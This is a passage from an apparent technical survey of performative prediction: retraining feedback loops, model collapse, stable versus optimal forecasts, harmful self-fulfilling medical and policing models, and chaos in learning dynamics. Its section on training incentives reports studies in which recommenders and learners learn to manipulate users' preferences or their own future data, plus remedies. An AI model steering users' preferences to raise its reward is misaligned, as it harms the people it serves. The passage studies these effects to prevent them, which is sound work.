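Researchers disagree about how far such loops lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety. Hardt cites work by Shumailov, Alemohammad, Dohmatob and their colleagues (2024), in which repeated training on generated data removed part of the original distribution or otherwise degraded the model. Hardt also cites Bertrand, Gerstgrasser and their colleagues (2024), who found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop. These findings need not conflict, because the outcome depends on how much real data remains in the training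 set.

Hardt's equation explains the stabilising effect of human text but cannot produce collapse, because it leaves out sampling error. With only generated text (s = 1), the equation leaves the model unchanged. A real training set is finite, so rare words can disappear from it. A word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that copies the frequencies in that sample cannot produce it, and the word can return only through human text. If a tenth of each later sample is human text, the word has about a 10 per cent chance of returning in each round.

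Human text can play this role only if it stays independent of the models. That independence weakens when people pick up phrases from chatbots or when developers mistake generated pages for human writing.

### Populations that respond gradually

Borrowers and drivers take time to adapt, so the data may also depend on earlier models. Brown and colleagues consider a population whose next distribution changes by at most ε per unit of change in either its current distribution or the model. Retraining in every round then converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ again describe the loss. This condition is stricter than the one without memory. Their example in the first section, where memory lowered the threshold from 1 to 1/2, shows that a stricter condition is needed in general.

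The population's memory can also help. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies the gradual response described in the first section, where the population keeps a share λ of its old distribution in each period. If the model predicts a mean θ and the mean outcome eventually settles at 1 + εθ, where ε can be negative, each retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by λ + (1 − λ)ε.

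| Coefficient ε | Factor per round, no memory | Factor per round, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 (growing oscillation) | −0.25 (settles) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (settles) | 0.95 (settles more slowly) |
| 1.5 | 1.5 (runs away) | 1.25 (runs away more slowly) |

Like the smaller retraining steps in the previous section, this kind of memory can stop an oscillation but not a runaway, because it leaves the eventual response unchanged. In the example from Brown and colleagues, memory instead increases the eventual response, which makes convergence harder. An analyst therefore needs to know both how far the population will eventually move and how fast.

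When an environment responds slowly, its eventual response is easy to underestimate. Ray and colleagues use data from SFpark, a pilot project in which San Francisco adjusted parking prices block by block to keep 60 to 80 per cent of spaces occupied. For one block, they estimate that a price increase of one dollar eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points, with λ about 0.959 per week. The city changed prices roughly every eight weeks. After eight weeks, drivers would have made only 28 per cent of their eventual response, so occupancy would have fallen by about 4.5 points. An analyst who took this for the full effect would underestimate drivers' sensitivity to price by a factor of 3.5.

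Ray and colleagues propose algorithms that hold each decision fixed for a while so that the population can approach its long-run response. The algorithms are designed to find the decision with the lowest long-run loss, which may differ from the stable one. In simulations of that block, changing prices every eight weeks brought occupancy to the target at lower prices than the city charged. The simulated drivers' responses came from a straight line fitted to the pilot's initial and final data, so the comparison doesn't show how real drivers would have reacted.

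Waiting reduces the number of retrainings but usually takes longer overall. In the example from Brown and colleagues with ε = 0.4, retraining in every round removes 99 per cent of the initial distance in 21 rounds. Waiting about five rounds for the population to settle before each retraining takes 12 retrainings but 60 rounds. Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a lending simulation in which three groups learned of each new model at different times. During the first ten rounds, the group that responded first received about 2 per cent more favourable predictions than the group that responded last, whether or not the lender waited.

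In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimate the long-run response from recent updates instead of waiting for it. They measure how the population's next state depends on the model and the current state, then calculate where the population would settle. On the parking block, a one-dollar increase lowers occupancy by about 0.64 points in the first week. Dividing by 1 − λ = 0.041 gives a long-run drop of about 16 points.

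This calculation is sensitive to error when the population responds slowly. If λ is estimated at 0.939 instead of 0.959, the long-run effect appears to be about 11 points, and if λ is estimated at 0.979, it appears to be 31. Izzo and colleagues add small random changes to the model so that the data vary enough to make the estimates, much as an adaptive controller may need a probing signal.

Some of the data may also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution as

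(1 − a)D(θ) + aP(t),

where a is the share that does not respond to the model and P(t) is the distribution of that share at time t. The factor for retraining falls from ρ to (1 − a)ρ. If ρ is 1.5 and 40 per cent of the data do not respond, the factor is 0.9, and retraining converges as long as P(t) stays fixed.

If P(t) changes, the stable model moves, and retraining lags behind it. When the stable model moves a distance v each round and the factor is c, the lag settles at no more than v/(1 − c), which is 10v for c = 0.9 and 2v for c = 0.5. In a credit-scoring simulation, Lee and Zrnic found that a larger share of data that do not respond to the model reduced the total excess loss when P(t) was fixed but increased it when P(t) changed at random. Adding such data therefore helps only if they are fairly steady.

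The regret argument extends to populations with any kind of memory. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, the models deployed by a no-regret algorithm have an average loss at most Regret(T)/T above that of the best single model, again on average over the sampled data. But the single model's loss is measured on data that the deployed models helped to produce. If a music platform's recommendations have narrowed its listeners' tastes, its models may satisfy the guarantee by predicting those tastes almost perfectly. The guarantee does not cover what people would be listening to if the platform had recommended different music from the start.

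## Judging whether the settled state is acceptable

If retraining converges, it ends at a performatively stable model, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes as one that shapes the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight. Such a model can fit the data well whether the borrowers, patients or listeners are better or worse off. An analyst might therefore also look for the model with the lowest loss after accounting for its effect on the data, but the more harmful state can be the one with the lowest loss.

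### A more accurate forecast of a worse outcome

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, PR(θ), which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself produce. A model is stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that the stable model produced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that an optimal model's performative risk can never exceed a stable model's, but neither property implies the other.

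Suppose a bank forecasts that a group of borrowers will default with probability θ. A higher forecast means a higher interest rate, so the true probability of default is

p = 0.4 + 0.4θ.

Under squared loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the defaults are, and (p − θ)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest p, so it settles at θ = p = 0.667, where the loss is 0.222. But substituting for p in the loss gives PR(θ) = 0.4 − 0.4θ + 0.2θ², which falls until θ reaches 1. The optimal forecast is therefore 1, which has a loss of 0.20 and raises the probability of default to 0.8.

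| What the bank aims for | Forecast | Probability of default | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fit to the data the forecast produces (stable) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| The lowest squared loss (optimal) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| The fewest defaults | 0 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

The optimal forecast is wrong about a fifth of the borrowers, but it has the lower loss because the borrowers have become more predictable. This change would be welcome if the event were finishing school, but it is harmful if the event is a default or a relapse. Squared loss is the same in both cases. If p were 0.2 + 0.4θ, the optimal forecast would be 0, and moving there from the stable forecast would cut defaults from 33 to 20 per cent. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes this as a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering people toward good ones.

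Optimizing a model for accuracy can also widen a gap between groups. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, two groups have outcome probabilities of 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, the groups' outcome probabilities would differ by 20 percentage points if forecasts had no effect. With ε = 0.3, they differ by 29 points under the stable model and 35 under the optimal one.

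When the model's influence is weak, stable and optimal models lie close together. Let d be the distance between them, and let L be the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to the optimal model's data must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. The switch can lower that loss by at most Lεd, so d is at most 2Lε/γ. For the bank, L = 1, ε = 0.4 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.333.

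Optimality is also much harder to check than stability, because the analyst has to compare every possible model on the data it would produce.

### Accurate models that harm

A medical prediction model can harm people and still pass an accuracy test. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects, and so treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the treatment now goes to the patients who benefit least.

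To illustrate the effect on accuracy with invented numbers, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40 per cent of them survive six months with treatment and 20 per cent without. If the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half.

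Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, would at first reveal a change, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent now survive. Retraining removes this warning, because the new model predicts 20 per cent, the centre continues to withhold treatment, and 20 per cent survive. The new model is performatively stable and perfectly calibrated on current data.

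van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated from before deployment to after it only if it changed no treatment decisions, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model therefore has to lose some calibration when doctors start to use it. A change in AUC can be good or bad news, depending on the earlier policy:

| Patients the new policy treats | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
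|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes a single yes-or-no feature, an earlier policy that treated everyone alike and an unchanged mix of patients. Under these assumptions, the simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a helpful model because its AUC has fallen. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions. If a high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission, the prediction turns out wrong even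 though it helped the patient.

A self-fulfilling model can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients and ECMO then improves enough to help them, the improvement will not appear in the data, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

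These cases are constructed, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a particular model helps through a trial that gives some randomly chosen care-givers access to it and compares patients' outcomes. Where only routine records exist, *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) proposes separating three steps: whether the clinician used the model, whether the treatment decision followed its recommendation, and whether the patient received the treatment. Overall rates for these steps can hide which patients lost treatment.

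In policing, a model can influence which crimes are recorded as well as the crimes themselves. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which a brief rise in crime or a bad prediction sends more police to an area, they discover more crime there, and the model then predicts more. Suppose two districts have equal crime and police record crime in proportion to their patrols. If the department starts with a 60–40 split and allocates patrols by recorded crime, the data will always appear to support that split. The same is true of any other starting split. If the department instead sends extra patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, the gap grows.

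*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found such concentration in a simulation of Baltimore, where police were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that predictive mapping systems in the United States often predicted many times more crime for areas that were not mostly white. This is evidence of a disparity, but it doesn't show how much of the disparity came from feedback. If patrols deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest they may, deterrence counteracts the feedback.

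A model's own users can also be misleading evidence. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies models that influence both the people in the sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them, so an app could predict its existing users well and fail on new ones. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

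### When training rewards steering

Ordinary retraining does not pursue the extra accuracy available to the bank. The slope of the performative risk in that example is

PR′(θ) = 2(θ − p) + 0.4(1 − 2θ).

The term 2(θ − p) is the slope of the loss with the data held fixed, and refitting brings it to zero. The term 0.4(1 − 2θ) comes from the borrowers' response, which refitting leaves out. At the stable forecast this second term is −0.13, so a higher forecast would reduce the loss. Training will exploit this only if some part of it compares models on the data that each one caused.

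That comparison can enter by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. In their terms, an incentive exists whenever a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and it stays hidden if training would not lead the learner to that behaviour. They built two small tests in which a learner could improve its performance by changing its future data, although the designer did not want it to.

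In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if its prediction for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number stops varying in the next round. Predicting slightly above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the second number's variance in the next.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

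| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, so an agent rewarded in training only for the current round should defect. But constant defection earns −0.5 per round, while constant cooperation earns 0.

Plain learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With the same loss and rewards, large populations often learned to sacrifice present performance for easier data later. This happened even when selection used scores from only one round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to score well and be copied. Even without population-based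 training, a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to optimise only the current reward.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them and more loyal when they like it. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, and below that level it caused less shift than ordinary training. The simulation assumes that recommendations change interests, so it is evidence about the training method, not about real readers.

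*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement. The simulated users' preferences could move around a circle. Users chose less randomly at some points on the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. The paper scores the items users chose by three standards: their current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

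| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when measured by the users' initial preferences. Adding the other two scores to the training objective, which penalises shifts away from those preferences, made this value positive but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommender was trained and evaluated on the same scores, so its improvement doesn't show that they capture what users would object to. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which long-run training would lead to manipulation.

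A company would not know how its users' preferences change, so the researchers also trained a model of these changes on records of simulated users' choices. Evaluations with that model gave the unpenalised long-run recommender too high a total, 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised one. The method needs a formula for how preferences lead to choices, which would be hard to specify for real people.

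### Removing the incentive

A short-sighted objective is only a partial remedy, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. It can help because a learner that ignores the future gains nothing by changing it. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first step at −100, but once changed, he rates every later step at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. A system with a shorter horizon has no incentive to influence him.

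Clickbait, by contrast, raises engagement at once but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon favours it and a longer horizon would discourage it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Tests by Krueger and colleagues show that a designer can also add a longer horizon unintentionally, through the way training selects among learners.

Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, a remedy that rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from any change a learner makes. In the small tests, it brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of plain learners, except that cooperation still reached up to 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work well in the news simulation.

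*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing one route to reward instead of shortening the horizon. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had followed a baseline that the action can't affect.

In one example of a path-specific objective, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. The short way is worth 10 and the long way 1, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

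A learner that ignores its influence on its environment still has that influence. In the bank example, retraining treats the current probability of default as given, and so creates no incentive to raise it, but defaults still settle at 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under a forecast of zero. Similarly, when Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation, their objective slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

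One reply is that accidental influence is often less dangerous than influence that training has optimised. Farquhar and colleagues compare a person's political beliefs to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but is unlikely to open through random fumbling. They accept that they are assuming this robustness, and that the assumption fails if, for example, the content that interests people most also radicalises them. The argument also seems weak for the bank, where high rates cause defaults whatever the bank intends. The method also needs a causal model of the environment, because experiments alone can't identify the required effects over several steps.

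Krueger and colleagues also argue that preventing all influence would be the wrong goal. People should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments, and a learner with an incentive to keep preferences fixed might interfere with that. A designer still has to measure unintended influence and decide how much of it to allow.

### Choosing the objective

A designer can let the learner follow the environment, optimise through it, or limit how far it changes. Fybish and Susnjak report Khosrowi's account of a related dispute between an "appraisal" view, on which a model's influence may be good, and a "mitigation" view, on which it should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values distort a model until it loses credibility, and mitigation may sacrifice real benefits.

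Following the environment means retraining until the model is stable. This approach needs the least knowledge because the analyst can check the result on current data. It suits cases where the model has little influence or where every likely end state is acceptable. However, a stable model can keep people in a bad state that nobody chose, as the cancer centre example shows.

Optimising through the environment makes sense when people agree on which outcomes are good. A collision warning should prevent the collision it predicts, and a school wants the students it rates as high-risk to graduate. The loss then has to include the value of the outcome as well as the accuracy of the forecast. If the bank adds a penalty w for each default, with w between 0 and 1, its best forecast becomes 1 − w. A penalty of 1/3 happens to give the stable forecast of 0.667, and a penalty of 1 gives a forecast of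 0 and the fewest defaults. The data can't determine w, so someone has to choose it.

A forecast of 0 is also false, since 40 per cent of the borrowers would still default. This happens because the bank uses the same number to forecast default and to set the interest rate. Kim and Perdomo separate the two uses by learning how likely the outcome is under each possible decision. A bank with such a predictor could charge the low rate and still report a 40 per cent risk, and could compare several objectives without retraining. They prove that a reasonably simple predictor of this kind exists for any set of bounded losses and decision rules that are simple to compute, however complicated the true responses are. Learning it requires data from randomly assigned decisions, and the method does not cover people who change their features to get a better prediction.

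Limiting change is attractive when nobody knows which end state is best but the starting point seems tolerable. The result then depends heavily on the baseline against which change is judged. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change what people want, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the example with Bob, only doing nothing meets that condition.

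For a bank, the baseline might be last year's lending. A limit on change would stop a new model from raising default rates, but if the bank had been refusing loans in a poor neighbourhood, the limit would also slow any attempt to start lending there.

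## Looking for cycles, chaos and several end states

Judging an end state makes sense only if the joint system settles, and settles in the same place wherever it starts. It may instead cycle forever, wander within bounds without repeating itself, or end up in different places depending on where it began.

### Cycles, chaos and Lyapunov exponents

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system repeats and that nearby paths approach. Retraining happens in rounds, so the loop is a repeating sequence of models. Mixing several models can be stable on average while the outcomes keep cycling.

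Chaos is motion that stays within bounds and never repeats, and in which tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially on average. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures that growth. If δ(t) is a very small gap between two paths, then over a long run

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)|e^(λt).

A positive exponent λ in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos. The bound matters because the runaway cases in the first section also have a positive λ, but they diverge.

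Lyapunov exponents differ from Lyapunov functions, which are formulas that analysts construct to prove stability from every starting point in a region. An exponent is a number that analysts usually estimate from a simulated path, so it may not describe any other path.

### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in a pair of very simple learners. Each player keeps a probability for each move and raises it when the move does better than the player's average. With x for the first player's probabilities and y for the second's, the equations are

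xᵢ′ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

yᵢ′ = yᵢ[(Bx)ᵢ − y·Bx].

(Ay)ᵢ is the average score of move i against the opponent's current move probabilities, and x·Ay is the first player's overall average score. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. On a tie, the first player gains ε and the second loses ε, so the game remains zero-sum.

Sato and colleagues always started the second player with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for rock, paper and scissors. They started the first player with 0.5 for rock and a small probability for paper, which they varied. The table gives the largest Lyapunov exponent for each start.

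| First player's initial probability of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When ties earn no reward, the Lyapunov exponents are zero to within the accuracy of the calculation. At ε = 0.25, learning is chaotic when it starts at 0.03 and regular when it starts at 0.04, so a tester who started only at 0.04 would miss the chaos. There is a regular path arbitrarily close to any chaotic one.

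With an exponent of 0.062, a gap grows a thousandfold in about 112 time units, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only that long.

Despite the chaos, these players earn the same long-run average payoff on every path as they would at the Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random with equal odds. Their payoffs do vary more along the way. Chaotic learning doesn't always match the equilibrium payoff, however. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes learners with fixed step sizes whose average payoff is lower than at equilibrium.

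When the game is not zero-sum, a long period with little change can look like convergence. Sato and colleagues set the payoffs for ties to 0.1 and −0.05 and found that a player stays close to one pure move, then switches to the next. The stays vary irregularly in length but get longer on average, so a short trial could fall entirely within one of them.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, let the learners forget. For the first player,

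xᵢ′/xᵢ = β[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ),

where β is the sensitivity to reward and α the rate at which memory fades. The second player follows the same rule with B and with x and y exchanged. Forgetting pulls the probabilities back toward equality.

This learner always settles when its opponent's strategy is fixed. If u is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two of its moves, and k is the constant difference between their payoffs, then u′ = βk − αu, so u converges to βk/α. Two such learners playing each other may not settle. With α = 0.01 and the first player receiving 0.5 for a tie, Sato and Crutchfield found a limit cycle when the second player received 0.025 for a tie, and a chaotic attractor when it received −0.365. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive over a significant part of the range they tried.

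Larger games seem no less prone to cycles and chaos. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) simulated random two-player games in which each player had 50 possible moves, and found limit cycles or chaotic attractors over a large part of the parameter range. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range in which learning reaches a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Both papers studied randomly generated games, and engineers may choose games in which learning is more stable. But Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups of human players in a laboratory.

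### Several predictors sharing one population

Hedge funds that predict a price also move it when they trade on their predictions. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, model this with predictors that all forecast the same outcome,

outcome = (θ⁰ − Σ wᵢθⁱ)·features + noise,

where θⁱ is predictor i's model and wᵢ its influence, such as a fund's capital. The minus sign makes the predictions self-defeating. Each model is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. In every round, a predictor multiplies each weight by e^(−η × slope of its loss) and rescales the total to 1.

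Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given influences, small enough learning rates bring all the models to the performatively stable point, which is also optimal in this setting. The proof requires features that are not redundant, learning rates of comparable size, starting weights above zero and some regularity at the fixed points. They also show that, with two features and a common learning rate η, the system becomes chaotic once the total influence W = Σwᵢ is large enough, however small η is. This result assumes that each feature's variance exceeds the covariance between them. It also holds for a single predictor with enough influence.

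Their simulation shows where the change occurs. The features are independent, with variances of 3 and 7, and all predictors start from the same model, so one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

p(t+1) = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(s(p − 0.7))), with s = 20η(1 + W).

The fixed point is p = 0.7. The map's slope there is 1 − 0.21s, so the point is stable when s is below about 9.5. The table uses η = 0.05.

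| Total influence W | Slope at the fixed point | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | settles at 0.7 |
| 8 | −0.89 | oscillates, then settles at 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.31 | alternates between 0.50 and 0.90 |
| 14 | −2.15 | chaotic in simulation |

If each predictor has an influence of 1, a system of eight settles, but adding a ninth starts a cycle. At W = 14, a run that starts at p = 0.2 moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and then 0.472, and a tiny change in the starting value grows about 800-fold in 25 rounds. Piliouras and Yu found that the erratic behaviour persists when the predictors estimate their slopes from samples. Reducing η below about 0.032 would make the fixed point stable again.

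The theorem establishes Li–Yorke chaos: there are uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and separate again. Those starting points may still be so rare that a typical run never behaves this way, so the simulation adds evidence about typical runs that the theorem doesn't provide. The proof also excludes the case where both features have the same variance, in which strong influence would make almost every run alternate between two values.

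### Several attractors and the burden of proof

A system that always settles can still have several end states. Ljung's classifier from the section on learning speed had a second stable fixed point, which only one of several simulation runs reached. A Hopfield network, a type of neural network that stores patterns as fixed points, has a separate basin around each pattern. Tests that start in one basin give no information about what happens in another, no matter how many are run.

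Random starts can miss a small harmful basin. If the basin contains 1 per cent of the starting points, 100 random runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. These figures assume that testers draw starting points in the same proportions as users will, but an attacker will choose them differently.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) argues that chaos and multiple attractors are both easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, and one run that settles somewhere new can demonstrate another attractor. Ruling out either requires showing that it is absent across every state the system could reach. A system can also have one property without the other. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of the weather, has only chaos, Hopfield networks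 have only multiple attractors, and Chua's circuit, an electronic oscillator, can have both.

Two runs that start close together can diverge even if the system isn't chaotic. If they start on either side of the boundary between two basins, they will separate and settle into different end states. To call the system chaotic, the tester has to see that it stays bounded and that small gaps between runs keep growing along the path. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting, since either kind of separation is enough to spoil a prediction.

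Systems with random steps still need these checks. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such systems have Lyapunov exponents too, although noise can push a system out of a shallow attractor. The environment's reactions may help by steadying an otherwise unstable path, or hurt if users reward the habits that keep a system where it is.

### Evidence from language models

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy that chaos and multiple attractors are plausible in AI systems that keep learning. They note that the operations that combine words in a context or manage stored memories are nonlinear and high-dimensional, and that weight updates move through a loss landscape with many local minima. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of this analogy on models with fixed weights, in which only the text changes.

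In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of one). In about 90 per cent of the pairs of runs, the texts were identical for a while, then separated rapidly from the first differing token. Jaca and colleagues regard this as a signature of chaos. But the gap between runs jumped rather than growing smoothly, so they could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent and used the time to the first differing token instead. When they restricted the model's attention to a window of intermediate length, the altered prompt fell outside the window and the runs never separated. The overall behaviour looks more like crossing a decision threshold than steady exponential growth.

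Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, studied thresholds directly. They had five agents, all running the same 7-billion-parameter model, discuss health financing for 20 rounds. Repeated runs with nothing changed produced identical transcripts. They then disturbed the model's internal state at one token. When the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 11.8 per cent of 5,120 trials. When one token was clearly the most probable, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. Of 15 changed transcripts they continued to the end, three led to a different final decision. They do not claim that the system is chaotic, and because they chose those 15 cases, the result does not show how often decisions would change in use.

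A model's behaviour can depend on its history as well as on small disturbances. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 200 rounds. One category of output made up about 4 per cent of rounds for a copy on its own and about 25 per cent for a copy that received the other's messages, although the sender hardly ever produced that category. In a separate example, five scripted questions in one order led the model to agree that hurting people is fun. In the reverse order, which began with a question about vaccines, it answered each of the four questions about hurting someone with one "Yes" and a string of "No". Five messages are too few to show whether the difference would last, as it would if the system had two attractors.

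Other results point to orderly behaviour. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups of language models settle within the range of their members' underlying beliefs, though it had to infer those beliefs by fitting a model of deliberation. Jaca and colleagues cite Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who found that when a language model paraphrases text repeatedly, its outputs settle into a cycle.

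None of these experiments measures a large model whose weights change during use. It is reasonable to expect such a model to be sensitive to small changes, but describing it as chaotic in the strict sense is still only an analogy.

### Checks that an analyst can run

An analyst should begin with an exact replay, using the same start, inputs and random numbers. If two identical runs differ, the cause is in the hardware or software, and later comparisons will be hard to interpret. The next step is to change the start slightly and record the average growth rate of the gap,

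(1/t) ln(|δ(t)|/|δ(0)|).

Measuring how fast two runs separate works only while the gap between them is small. In a bounded system the gap eventually stops growing, so the calculated rate falls toward zero even if the system is chaotic. Analysts usually solve this by moving the second run back close to the first after each short stretch and averaging the rates. For text, they can record when the first difference appears and whether it changes a decision.

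An analyst can look for several attractors by giving copies of the system different histories, including the same experiences in a different order, and then feeding them all identical inputs. If the copies converge, the different histories had only a temporary effect, but copies that stay apart may be in different basins of attraction.

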